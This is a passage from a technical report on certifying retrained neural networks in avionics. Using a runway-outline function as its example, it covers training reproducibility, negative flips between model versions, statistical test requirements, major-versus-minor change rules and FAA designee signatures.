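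Reproducing a run on different hardware takes longer. Donaghy and colleagues computed every sum in the same order on all supported machines, which made training a language model 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Rhyner and colleagues found a faster method for the 4-bit format. Their program checks whether a sum is small enough to fit into the available digits without rounding. If it is, the order cannot affect the result, so the program keeps the fast result. Otherwise, it usually recomputes the sum exactly. In their tests, training states matched bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA hardware over 200 steps, and the method added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step at the larger input sizes.

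These slowdowns matter much more for a large language model than for a runway finder. If an ordinary run takes one day, a run that is 6.8 times slower takes about a week, which is short compared with a certification project. Keeping the special software working for decades would be the larger burden.

In return, the applicant can prove where the weights came from. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every training step so that an outsider can replay a step and check the result. Without this, they argue, someone could add undisclosed data and nobody could prove it. Checking only a sample of steps gives limited protection. If someone tampered with one of 1,000 segments, an auditor who replayed 50 at random would have a 5% chance of finding it. The runway network, however, is small enough to replay in full.

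Even if a training run can be replayed exactly, its score may be due to a lucky seed. The networks in Coakley and Gundersen's study all trained deterministically, but their scores depended heavily on the seed.

**Archiving the weights and treating training as a past event** is by far the cheapest policy. A network with 50 million 32-bit weights takes up 200 megabytes, and the company only has to keep several copies in different places and check their hashes periodically. It can then rebuild the flight software from the archived weights, source code and compiler, and retest exactly what is on the aircraft.

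Much of the case for a set of weights rests on the data used to train them. If the company cannot repeat the training run, its only evidence that the weights came from the 200,000 listed images is its own record. One can defend relying on that record by comparing the weights to source code, which DO-178C requires a company to keep without requiring anyone to reproduce the programmer's thinking. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer can judge source code without knowing its history.

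**The applicant can accept a retrained model within stated statistical limits.** This means training the network several times, measuring the spread and accepting a later run that falls inside it. Most of the work is repeated training and testing, and a few runs are not enough. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of an image model using three seeds each. Two versions differed by 0.03 points on average, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to +1.7. With 20 seeds and the same spread, the interval would shrink to about 0.33 points either side.

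Limits taken from past runs also reject some good models. Suppose the applicant uses the lowest score among 20 runs as its limit. If nothing about the training changes, the next run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of coming last and failing. This holds for any distribution of scores, including lopsided ones, which are common in practice. The applicant would need such a limit for each operating condition, and the chance of failing at least one rises with the number of limits.

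| Policy | Duplicate | Regenerate | Retest | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit training | Yes | Yes, while the required software and hardware last | Yes | Yes, from a known starting point |
| Archived weights | Yes | The flight program, but not the weights | Yes | Only through a new training run with an uncertain result |
| Statistical limits | No | Only a similar model | Only the replacement | Yes, with a known spread |

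The statistical policy is not sufficient by itself because it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, while aircraft carry one particular file. A replacement file from the same procedure would need its own verification.

For the runway function, the archived weights should be the controlled product. The applicant should also train in deterministic mode, which adds little overhead on one computer and allows the origin of the weights to be checked for at least a few years. Before release, the applicant should repeat the training with perhaps 20 seeds to measure how much the results vary in each operating condition. It will need those figures for version 1.1 to distinguish the effect of the snow images from the variation between seeds.

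### How a bad baseline shows itself

The clearest sign that a baseline cannot be rebuilt is an archived run that no longer produces the released weights. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026), a study of software that sorts medical literature, describes a similar case. The program set its random seeds, but two runs of the same command gave different results. The researchers suspected a library that speeds up arithmetic, but the results still differed after they switched it off. They never isolated the cause and reported the spread instead. That is reasonable in research, but an applicant in that position could not claim that its baseline regenerates the weights.

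Hashes recorded during the original run make the cause much easier to find, because the engineer can look for the first one that differs:

- If the initial weights differ, the archive probably lacks a seed or contains the wrong version of the framework.
- If the initial weights match but the first batch of images differs, the fault is in the data, the manifest or the loading order.
- If everything matches until step 41,200, something may have happened there that nobody recorded, such as a crash and a restart on a different number of GPUs.

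Without those hashes, the engineer can check a rebuild only by its test scores. Suppose 20 runs of version 1.0 scored between 96.1% and 97.0%, and a rebuild from the archive scores 94.8%. Rounding is unlikely to explain the drop, and missing images or a wrong setting is more plausible. A score of 96.5% would be only weak evidence that the archive is complete, because the archive could have lost a few hundred images without moving the score outside its normal range.

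The applicant should therefore attempt a rebuild using only the archive before approving the baseline. Someone who did not run the original training should do it, on a different computer of the same type. If a file is missing at this stage, a developer probably still has it on their machine and remembers what it was for.

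## Assessing a retrained model as a change

A reproducible baseline gives the applicant a fixed point for judging version 1.1. With conventional software, engineers judge a new version through a change impact analysis. They identify the parts of the program a change could affect and repeat the reviews and tests for only those parts. Retraining a model undermines this analysis, without which a small correction could require as much verification as the original release.

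### How the analysis works on ordinary code

The FAA currently has fairly little material on the subject. In AC 20-115D, it asks anyone who modifies previously approved software to determine the extent of the changes, their impact, and the verification needed to show that the software still performs its intended function. The applicant then summarizes the results in the PSAC or the Software Accomplishment Summary. The relevant paragraph of the AC covers software approved under older editions of DO-178, but it relies on section 12.1 of DO-178C, which covers modifications in general. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), also still active, lists what the analysis should consider, including tools, hardware, interfaces and configuration data. The FAA labels this document complementary information, not guidance.

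The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), Order 8110.49, gives the fullest account of how to assess a software change, but the agency cancelled it in March 2018. Its replacement, also titled *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), leaves out the chapters on software changes because their topics had moved to the two circulars or been dropped. The old order still explains the method well, but an applicant should not cite it as current policy.

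An engineer might lower the contrast threshold of the hand-written runway finder from 40 to 25 so that it can find the faint edges of a runway under snow. The analysis of this change starts from the released baseline, the problem report about snow and the one changed line. The engineer traces that line to the requirement that sets the threshold, and from there to the requirement's tests.

Next, the engineer looks for parts of the program that the new threshold could affect even though nobody plans to change them. The AIA, a US aerospace trade association, calls these "affected areas" (AIA, 2022). Data flow analysis follows the values, and control flow analysis follows the order in which functions run. Here the edges go to a routine that fits the outline and to another that decides whether the outline is reliable enough to display. The change could affect both, although their code stays the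 same.

Some effects of a change do not follow the flow of data. For example, a lower threshold lets more candidate edges through, so the fitting routine may take longer. The cancelled order therefore included timing and memory analyses, and gave a timing margin below 10% and a memory margin below 5% as examples of a possible adverse effect on safety. It also covered changes to the compiler and to the partitions that keep one function from interfering with another.

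The engineer identifies three affected routines. The team reruns the tests for those routines, adds tests for faint edges, and runs some wider regression tests in case the analysis missed something. The team keeps the existing evidence for the camera interface and the code that draws the outline. If the engineer is unsure whether a routine is affected, a colleague can settle the question by reading the code.

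### What the same analysis finds for version 1.1

Much of the analysis still applies after retraining. The architecture and the flight program are the same, so control flow, timing, memory use, inputs and outputs should not change, provided the new weights stay under the ceiling agreed for version 1.0. The applicant should record each finding, because the findings justify keeping most of the evidence about the program.

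No requirement traces to any particular weight, and practically every outline depends on nearly all the weights, so retraining affects the whole function.

Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training data for their sign-reading network as requirements for the model and reviewed it for accuracy and consistency. Applied to the runway function, this approach lets a reviewer assess part of the change by checking whether the 10,000 snow images are outlined correctly and show the intended conditions. But the reviewer cannot infer from a photograph of a snowy runway what outline the network will draw on a dry one at sunset.

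In the cancelled order, the FAA said that counting changed lines of code could not show that a change was minor. An applicant might make a similar argument about a retrained model, that its weights have hardly moved. The order's examples of possible minor changes included a new gain setting within a band that had already been tested and approved. It is unclear whether new weights could count as settings within a tested band.

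Testing both ends of each weight's range would not be enough to approve new weights within those ranges, at least for a network of more than trivial size. A gain is one number, and engineers who have tested both ends of its range often have good reason to expect similar behaviour in between. In a network with millions of weights, every weight can stay within its old range while the combination is new. In the experiments by Kwok and colleagues described earlier, training error rose along the straight line between two trained networks, so weights between two good sets can perform worse than either set.

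The team therefore has to conclude from the analysis that retraining may have affected any outline. This finding is valid, but it gives the team no reason to skip any test of the network's behaviour. To learn what changed, the team has to run both versions on the same images and compare the results.

### Measuring what changed

A negative flip is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the number of these inputs divided by the number of all test inputs:

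$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{old right and new wrong}}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

A positive flip is the reverse, an old error that the new model fixes. With $E$ for the error rate and PFR for the positive flip rate, the two versions are related by

$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}} - \text{PFR} + \text{NFR}$$

The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the share of images an update fixes and the share it breaks. An update that fixes 1% of images and breaks none raises accuracy by one percentage point, and so does one that fixes 5% and breaks 4%.

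Negative flips are common. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if half of those differences were negative flips. In a comparison closer to the runway case, the new model had twice as many training images per class as the old one. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the images were negative flips. By the formula above, the update corrected the classification of about 8.9% of the images.

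Yan and colleagues also tried continuing to train the old model, instead of starting again from random weights, and still found negative flips.

Some researchers instead measure churn, which counts every changed prediction, whether the change is good or bad. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of models on random resamplings of the same chemistry data in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. Across nine data sets, the two models' accuracy differed on average by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions changed.

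The runway function should have fewer flips than the chemistry models. Their training sets held between 304 and 4,658 molecules, and two resampled sets shared only about 40% of the original entries. Version 1.1 of the runway function keeps all 200,000 of version 1.0's training images and adds 10,000. The new version's negative flip rate also cannot exceed its error rate, which should be low. The chemistry figures are a reason to measure flips, but they don't predict how many the runway function will have.

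#### Reducing the flips

Developers can train the new model to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, penalizes differences between the two models' outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model classified correctly. When the training data stayed the same, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

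The trade-off was much worse when the new model was trained on more data. The better-performing variant cut negative flips from 3.98% to 2.85% but raised the error rate from 23.65% to 24.77%, so it avoided about 1.1 points of new errors and lost about 2.3 points of corrections. That might occasionally be worthwhile for a safety function, if the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones. It looks like a poor general policy for the runway function, because that model is retrained to correct errors on snow.

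Averaging several models reduces flips without this loss of accuracy. When the training data was unchanged, groups of 16 networks reduced the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but required storing and running about 16 times as many weights. When the new model had more data, a smaller group reduced the rate only to 2.75%. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging networks trained on different resamplings of the data cut churn by 40% to 54%, while averaging networks that differed only in their starting weights did not reliably reduce it. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of networks, and the aircraft's computer would have to run all of them on every image.

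Other proposals need less computation. *ELODI* (2022) is designed to give the stability of a group of models while running only one, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the old and new weights. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies updates that add new classes of object. Its method needs one extra reference model during training. It reduced negative flips on a large image set from 9.15% to 6.09%, with almost no change in overall error. The runway function gains no new classes, so it might benefit less.

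All of these methods leave some flips, and the published results are mostly averages over whole test sets. An applicant who adopts one still has to check each operating condition. The PSAC for the runway function also fixes the architecture and training procedure, so the applicant would need the authority's agreement before adopting any of them.

### Comparing versions 1.0 and 1.1

Suppose the team runs both versions on 20,000 test images and marks each outline as acceptable or not:

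| | Version 1.1 right | Version 1.1 wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 right | 19,520 | 80 |
| Version 1.0 wrong | 180 | 220 |

Version 1.0 makes 400 errors and version 1.1 makes 300, so accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.5%. The retraining fixed 180 errors and introduced 80, which gives a negative flip rate of 80/20,000, or 0.4%.

A report should state the denominator of its regression rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the inputs that the old model got right. Here that gives 80/19,600, or 0.41%, but the result can differ greatly from the rate over all inputs when the old model is weak. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides by the new model's errors instead. Here, 27% of version 1.1's errors are ones that version 1.0 did not make, which is perhaps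 the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to replace version 1.0.

The team also needs to know whether the improvement could be luck. McNemar's test uses only the 260 images on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of those images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ errors fixed and $c$ new ones, the statistic is

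$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(180-80)^2}{260} = \frac{100^2}{260} \approx 38.5$$

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A value as high as 38.5 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million comparisons, so version 1.1 is almost certainly the better model overall on these images.

Now suppose the team separates out the 1,000 images taken with the sun low in front of the aircraft:

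| Images | Number | Version 1.0 errors | Fixed | New | Version 1.1 errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low sun | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 75 |
| All others | 19,000 | 380 | 175 | 20 | 225 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | 180 | 80 | 300 |

The error rate in low sun rose from 2.0% to 7.5%. McNemar's statistic for these images is $55^2/65$, about 46.5. The evidence that version 1.1 is worse in low sun is therefore even stronger than the evidence that it is better overall. Low-sun images are one twentieth of all the images but contain three quarters of the new errors. The extra snow images may have changed how the network handles large bright areas, though the comparison cannot establish the cause.

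The PSAC sets separate pass marks to catch a poor result in one condition even when the overall score is high, because better outlines on snow do not help a pilot landing towards a setting sun. Under a single requirement like the sign-reading network's 95%, version 1.1 would pass with 98.5%, even though its low-sun score is 92.5%.

The team can find the low-sun group only if it knows to look for it. It can calculate the sun's height and direction from the place and time recorded for each image. The team should check the conditions listed in the PSAC first, then look through all 80 new errors for anything they have in common. If it tests forty conditions at the 5% level, about two will probably look different by chance, so it should check any unexpected pattern on new images. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, which is much better than missing a real loss.

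Correlated images and a change of seed can both distort the counts. McNemar's test treats the images as independent, but if all 60 new low-sun errors came from two approaches, the team would have two bad approaches, not 60 separate failures. Some flips may also come from the change of seed, and the repeated runs made for the baseline help measure that effect. Errors caused by the seed still matter because the aircraft will carry the specific model file that makes them.

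The count also ignores the size of each error. An outline that slips just below the pass mark counts the same as one drawn around a taxiway, so someone should look at the images whose results flipped. An answer can also stay correct but become less robust, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats as a separate kind of regression. The team could check for this by repeating the comparison with slightly blurred or dimmed copies of the images.

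### What fresh evidence costs

If version 1.1 fails a pass mark because of the low-sun errors, the developers can add low-sun images and train version 1.2, but the team will then need new test images. The number needed depends on what the applicant wants to show.

The earlier formula for a test without failures, $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, also gives the number of independent trials $n$ needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below $p$:

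$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

The earlier example of fifty aircraft flying four approaches a day would supply 200 approaches a day:

| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches needed without a failure | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | about 300 | 1.5 days |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 15 days |
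| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 5 months |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 4 years |

Making the claim ten times stricter requires ten times as much evidence. A single failure raises the requirement from about $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$.

The bound suits rare and serious errors, such as an outline around a taxiway. An ordinary error rate of 1.5% can be estimated directly from the test results. If version 1.1 never outlines a taxiway in the 20,000 images, treating each image as a trial gives a bound of 3/20,000, or 0.015%. If the images came from only 1,000 approaches, with 20 frames from each, it is safer to treat each approach as a trial, which gives 3/1,000, or 0.3% of approaches.

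Besides independence, the bound assumes that the trials cover the conditions the aircraft will meet in service, in roughly the same proportions. A thousand approaches in sunshine are very weak evidence about performance in snow. Someone must also be able to recognize every failure. The team must set the number of trials in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing and stop after a lucky run. All the trials must use the same model, so retraining resets the count to zero.

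The applicant should take $p$ from the system safety assessment, after allowing for the monitor and for what the crew can see through the windscreen. The software level does not provide $p$, because it determines which DO-178C objectives apply, and meeting them does not show that the software has any particular failure rate. Safety assessments for large aircraft generally allow a major failure, the class behind Level C, no more often than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Testing for that rate directly would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 49 years for the example fleet at 6,100 hours a year.

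### Repeating everything or only part of it

After a retraining, the applicant can verify the whole function again or justify repeating only part of the work. Full re-verification is the obvious choice when an analysis finds the whole function affected, and it fits the draft standard's position that a deployed model must qualify on its own evidence. Running the stored images again takes little time. At ten images a second, the runway function processes 20,000 images in about 33 minutes, so there is hardly any reason to leave some out.

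The expensive parts are collecting new images, marking outlines in them by hand and flying test approaches. Nobody has a dependable way to predict which inputs are most likely to have flipped, so an applicant cannot reliably limit this work to those inputs. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to have high model uncertainty, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest. According to *ELODI*, flips also include mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence.

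Sheng and Lu tested several ways to predict which outputs would flip when a language model was updated. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, low confidence in the old model scored 0.74 to 0.84 on one set of multiple-choice questions, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on one set of programming tasks. No other signal worked everywhere either. Prastalo and Jablonka had more success by training one extra model and seeing which predictions changed. Reviewing the 30% of inputs that their method ranked least stable caught 58% to 100% of the flips. This is a good way to decide where to look harder, but at the lower end it misses about two flips in five, so it cannot justify skipping the other 70% of inputs.

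Replaying recorded flights, suggested earlier as a substitute for service history, is a better shortcut because it needs no prediction. An outline can go from right to wrong only if it moves, so the recordings don't have to be marked in advance, and people need to check only the images where the old and new models' outlines differ by more than a small tolerance. If that happens on 2% of 500,000 recorded frames, people check 10,000 images. This finds every negative flip in the recordings except those where the outline crosses the pass mark by moving less than the tolerance.

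It also lets the applicant reuse some of version 1.0's evidence. Since fixing errors can only help, the formula for error rates gives

$$E_{1.1} \le E_{1.0} + \text{NFR}$$

If the applicant has good evidence that version 1.0 fails on at most 2.5% of images, and that at most 0.5% are negative flips, then version 1.1 fails on at most 3%. Both limits must apply to the same operating conditions, and each needs somewhat more than 95% confidence for the combined claim to have 95%. The method cannot detect errors that both versions share.

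For version 1.1, the most defensible choice is a mixture:

- Repeat every test of the network's behaviour on stored images, including the comparison by operating condition.
- Search recorded flights for differences between the versions, and concentrate new image collection and flight tests on the conditions where differences appear and on the conditions the retraining was meant to improve.
- Keep the existing evidence on timing, memory and the camera interface, after confirming that the program is identical and the weights are within their limits.

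The last item is an ordinary change impact analysis and is well justified. The applicant should record the reason for each decision not to repeat a test, because a reviewer cannot infer it from the test results.

### Major or minor?

A change to an approved design must also be classified as minor or major under section 21.93 of Title 14. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major, with separate provisions for matters such as noise. The FAA (2009) explained in a draft circular, which survives in a copy edited by a trade group, that minor changes are approved under section 21.95 and major changes under section 21.97. The FAA can accept a method that lets an applicant proceed with a minor change before submitting the supporting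 data, but the applicant must submit that data to get a major change approved.

Neither of the current software circulars appears to explain how to apply this test to software. The cancelled order did, and its criteria are still a reasonable guide to what would concern an authority. They included whether a change increased the pilot's workload, altered the information displayed for flight decisions, or affected a function that could cause a major failure or let one go undetected. The runway function displays information to the crew, and as a Level C function it could contribute to a major failure, so almost any change to its behaviour would need a close look.

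An applicant could still argue that some retraining is minor. The purpose, crew procedures, operating conditions and flight program all stay the same. If the new version also met every pass mark and produced very few negative flips in any condition, then arguably nothing relevant to airworthiness would have changed appreciably.

The problem with this argument is that the rule covers any appreciable effect, not only harmful ones. The applicant retrained the model to noticeably improve its performance on snow. If version 1.1 succeeds, it is hard to claim that its reliability in winter has not changed appreciably, and if it does not, there is little reason to install it. Retraining that corrects a few trivial outlines might be a minor change, but retraining that makes the function usable in conditions where crews had learned to distrust it probably is not.

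The cancelled order also warned against treating a change to older software as minor if the system had experienced difficulties in service. Repeated pilot reports of bad outlines on snow could well count as such difficulties.

Version 1.1 as measured should be a major change because its error rate has nearly quadrupled in low sun, when the crew may find it hardest to check the outline against the view outside. Even without that increase, it should be a major change if snow were a new operating condition, because the applicant would then be extending the function. For later retrainings, a sensible default is to treat the change as major unless the comparison shows otherwise, and to agree beforehand on what the comparison must show with whoever has the authority to classify the change.

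AIA lists non-significant, significant and substantial major changes. These categories help determine whether the applicant must meet newer airworthiness rules than those that applied to the original design. Retraining one advisory function would normally be classed as non-significant.

The classification mainly affects how the applicant gets approval and does not measure how much testing the model needs. Even under the cancelled order, an applicant had to verify and document a minor change. The low-sun errors would have been just as dangerous if the applicant had filed version 1.1 as minor, and only the comparison by operating condition would have found them.

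## Obtaining a designee's signature and reading what it covers

Version 1.1 of the runway function is a major change, so the applicant must get the data behind it approved. FAA engineers can do this themselves or delegate part of it to a designated engineering representative (DER). The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), Order 8110.37F, requires a DER to have the agency's authorization before acting on a major change. The DER usually gets this authorization through the project's certification plan, where the applicant names each proposed DER and states whether that person will approve data or only recommend approval.

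The FAA appoints DERs in nine technical fields, and machine learning is not one of them. The DER for the runway function would probably be a systems and equipment engineer, who may know DO-178C well but have very little knowledge of how to train a network.

### Form 8110-3, block by block

A DER can approve technical data only by completing FAA Form 8110-3, "Statement of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards". The handbook's sample form for software is a good guide to what the signature covers, although it cites the older DO-178B.

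Blocks 1 to 5 identify the date, the aircraft and the applicant. Blocks 6 and 7 list the data by document number, revision, date and title. The sample lists revision A of a PSAC and revision B of a configuration management plan. The signature covers only those revisions. If the DER is leaving some of the data to others, the list has to make that clear, for example with the words "FAA APPROVAL REQUIRED".

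The data can be descriptive or substantiating. Descriptive data defines the design, and for the runway function it would include the weights and the architecture description. Substantiating data, such as the test results, shows that the design complies. A DER can approve descriptive data first and add the note "Substantiating data approval pending". A reader who saw the weights listed on a signed form but missed that note could easily assume that the DER had also accepted the test results.

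Block 8 gives the project number and the purpose of the data. In the sample, it also contains a warning that the development process is not complete until the accomplishment summary is approved. Both documents in the sample are plans, which a team writes before doing most of the work. An applicant could therefore hold a genuine, correctly completed Form 8110-3 for software that does not exist yet.

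Block 9 lists the exact regulations, with their amendment levels. The sample cites sections 1301 and 1309, "for software … aspects only". For a transport airplane these are sections 25.1301 and 25.1309, the general rules on intended function and tolerable failures. The FAA prohibits a DER from listing a regulation that the data in Block 6 does not support. Two plans cannot show that a system works, so the sample needs the limits in Blocks 8 and 9 to keep its claim reasonable. DO-178B appears only in the purpose block because the DER makes a finding about the regulations, and the software standard is the means of meeting them.

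The DER ticks either "Approve these data" or "Recommend approval of these data" in Block 10, below a printed statement that the DER has examined the data and found that they comply. Blocks 11 to 13 contain the signature, the DER's number and the technical field.

There is no official procedure for withdrawing a form after the DER submits it. If the DER discovers an error after the FAA has issued the certificate, the DER must tell the FAA, which then informs the design approval holder. If the low-sun errors came to light a year after the signature, the form would still look the same as when the DER signed it, so anyone relying on an old form should also check for later problem reports.

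### Approving data and approving a design

A DER who recommends approval must make the same determination of compliance as one who approves, but the FAA makes the final decision. The FAA gives recommend-only authority, for at most two years, to some new DERs who lack experience working with the agency, and it reserves some decisions for itself. A DER with full authority who has doubts about version 1.1 can't pass the problem on by ticking "recommend" and must discuss it with the FAA. If the agency agrees to make the finding, the DER sends the data with a written explanation and no Form 8110-3.

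Whichever box the DER checks, the design still needs FAA approval. The FAA gives it by issuing or amending a certificate once the applicant has shown compliance with every applicable regulation, and it never delegates that step to an individual. Version 1.1 might need forms from several DERs, covering software, the display and flight tests, and the FAA could still turn it down over a regulation that none of them had examined.

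### What the DER has to examine

The FAA tells DERs not to sign until all the substantiating data is available, understood and identified on the form. A DER may use other engineers to help evaluate the data but remains responsible for the approval. A draft revision of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* explicitly requires DERs to review all pertinent data completely, but it lets the agency's own engineers choose anything from a cursory look to a full evaluation, partly according to how much they trust the applicant.

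It is unclear what a complete review of a training set would involve. Checking the 10,000 snow images at five seconds each would take about 14 hours, and checking all 210,000 images would take about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A DER could reasonably review the data requirements, the labelling checks and a random sample, if the FAA agreed. A sample of 100 snow outlines would almost certainly reveal a widespread fault but would probably miss a rare one. If 5% of the snow outlines followed a snowbank, the chance of missing them all would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If only 0.1% did, the chance would be about 90%.

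The DER must understand the substantiating data, such as how the team chose the test images and scored the outlines, but does not need to be able to explain the weights. If the rule required the DER to understand the design as thoroughly as readable source code, no DER could sign for a network of useful size.

A DER who approves test data also vouches for having witnessed the critical parts of the test. The DER cannot send a colleague and, before witnessing the test, must confirm that the item under test matches its approved description or that someone has resolved any differences. For the runway function, that should include comparing the hash of the loaded weights with the one in the Software Configuration Index. The DER and the FAA agree beforehand on which conditions are critical. If they chose snow and did not think of low sun, where version 1.1 does worst, the DER could witness every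 required approach and properly sign for the results without seeing an approach in low sun.

### Decisions reserved for the FAA

A DER may not interpret regulations, and must consult the FAA when policy is unclear or before departing from existing procedures. This is a modest restriction for ordinary software, because AC 20-115D and DO-178C already settle most questions, but there is no accepted method for a trained model. A DER who decided alone that 299 test cases on snow were enough, or that a second network made up for missing traceability, would be very close to making policy. The FAA needs to settle such questions first, probably in an issue paper, and the DER can then judge the evidence against the FAA's position.

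Even then, the FAA may not delegate the finding to the DER. An applicant who proposes new or unproven technology must ask the FAA office managing the project whether delegation is appropriate. The agency also usually keeps the approval of test plans for novel techniques. In its draft, the FAA states the same rule and also encourages the use of DERs in such projects, because they can reduce the agency's workload. For the runway function, a DER could sensibly examine the flight program and the configuration records while the FAA judges the network's performance.

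DERs also have no authority to decide whether a change is major or minor. The company holding the design approval classifies the change, and the FAA accepts or rejects the classification. A DER may help with the analysis, but only as a representative of the company.

Minor changes rarely involve a DER. Under Order 8110.37F, a DER can approve data for a minor change only if the company decides that the data needs approval and the FAA project office has agreed in advance. In the stricter draft, Order 8110.37G, the FAA writes that companies should not use DERs to approve data for minor changes, and that needing one may be a sign that the change isn't minor or that the company lacks the skill to handle it.

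The draft has a placeholder instead of an effective date, so it is not in force in that form. The FAA's record for the *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) lists Order 8110.37F as active, but an applicant should ask the project office whether a final version of the new order has replaced it. Under either text, if the applicant had classified version 1.1 as minor and the FAA had not objected, probably no designee would have completed a Form 8110-3 or examined the low-sun results.

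DERs also may not use Form 8110-3 to approve data for a Technical Standard Order authorization (TSOA), a limit that affects many avionics makers. A TSOA confirms that a piece of equipment meets a minimum performance standard but does not approve its installation in an aircraft. DERs cannot approve the data because the process relies on the manufacturer's own statement that the equipment conforms. They can review the data or witness tests for the manufacturer, but without using their FAA authority. If the applicant sold the runway function as part of a display unit with a TSOA, a DER's form could cover the unit's compliance with the aircraft's airworthiness rules but not with the equipment standard.

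### Organizations as designees

The FAA can delegate findings to a company instead of an individual. Its rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) set up the current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Employees called unit members make the findings and record them on a different form, 8100-9. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024) describes the duties of DERs and unit members as very similar. However, the company has primary responsibility for overseeing its unit members, while the FAA oversees DERs directly. Some ODAs can also issue certificates, which DERs cannot.

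The FAA issued revised rules for ODAs, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), Order 8100.15C, on 1 October 2025. The agency's record for the previous edition, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (2013), gives 30 March 2026 as the cancellation date. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), companies have 12 months to submit revised procedures manuals and FAA teams have 15 months to approve them, so the changeover should finish around the start of 2027.

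The new order prohibits interference with unit members, as Congress required in a 2020 law. When it announced the draft, the FAA (2024) listed other protections from that law, including free communication between unit members and the agency and FAA approval of the people some companies select.

The order also bases oversight on risk instead of a fixed schedule. The FAA multiplies the severity of each delegated function by a likelihood, which it estimates from the number of corrective actions the company has not yet completed. That seems reasonable for established work, but a company that has just started retraining models may have few open corrective actions because nobody has had time to find its mistakes.

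Some people in the industry believe the FAA is phasing out DERs. *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, reprints an essay by Gary Leff that makes this case. Leff quotes the new order's expectation that ODA applicants will "significantly reduce the number of individual designees" performing the functions they want delegated. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), by the trade association NATA, also predicts fewer designees and quotes the FAA's reason, that managing organizations is more efficient. In AvBrief's *FAA Wants To Phase Out DERs*, critics object that small firms rely on independent DERs and can't afford to run an ODA.

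The quoted passage is about companies that apply for an ODA, and it does not end anyone else's appointment. AvBrief also links the phase-out to a draft order published on 24 November 2025, which appears to be the FAA (2025) notice on managing individual designees. NATA's *FAA Designees Transitioning to New Oversight System* (2025) describes changes to workflows, digital signatures and training but does not mention abolishing DERs. In its FAQ, the FAA denies that its long-term goal is to move designees into ODAs but acknowledges that the number of individual designees is falling. In the comments on the AvBrief article, one DER complains that the agency takes months or years to act on forms, while another reader says a local FAA office told them that independent DERs are staying. A gradual decline looks more likely than abolition. For now, a DER's signature counts as much as before, although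 a small applicant may find it harder to get one.

### Who signs in Europe

EASA does not appoint DERs. A company that designs aircraft or major changes to them normally holds a design organisation approval, and its compliance verification engineers check and sign the documents that show compliance. These engineers may not verify their own work. Their role is much like a DER's, but they sign on behalf of the company rather than EASA.

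EASA decides how closely to investigate each part of a project based on its novelty, complexity and criticality, and on the company's record. It can accept the parts it doesn't investigate on the company's declaration. A neural network would probably count as novel, so EASA's own specialists would likely examine it. An approved design organisation can also have the privilege of classifying changes and approving minor ones under procedures EASA has accepted. For a model the company often retrains, that privilege could matter more than who signs the compliance documents.

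### A cryptographic signature on the weights

Software engineers also talk about signing a model, but they mean something different. A cryptographic signature shows that a file came from someone holding a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, a long-established method, the signer turns the file's hash $h$ into a signature $s$ using the private number $d$. Anyone can check it with the public numbers $e$ and $n$:

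$$s = h^d \bmod n \qquad\qquad s^e \bmod n = h$$

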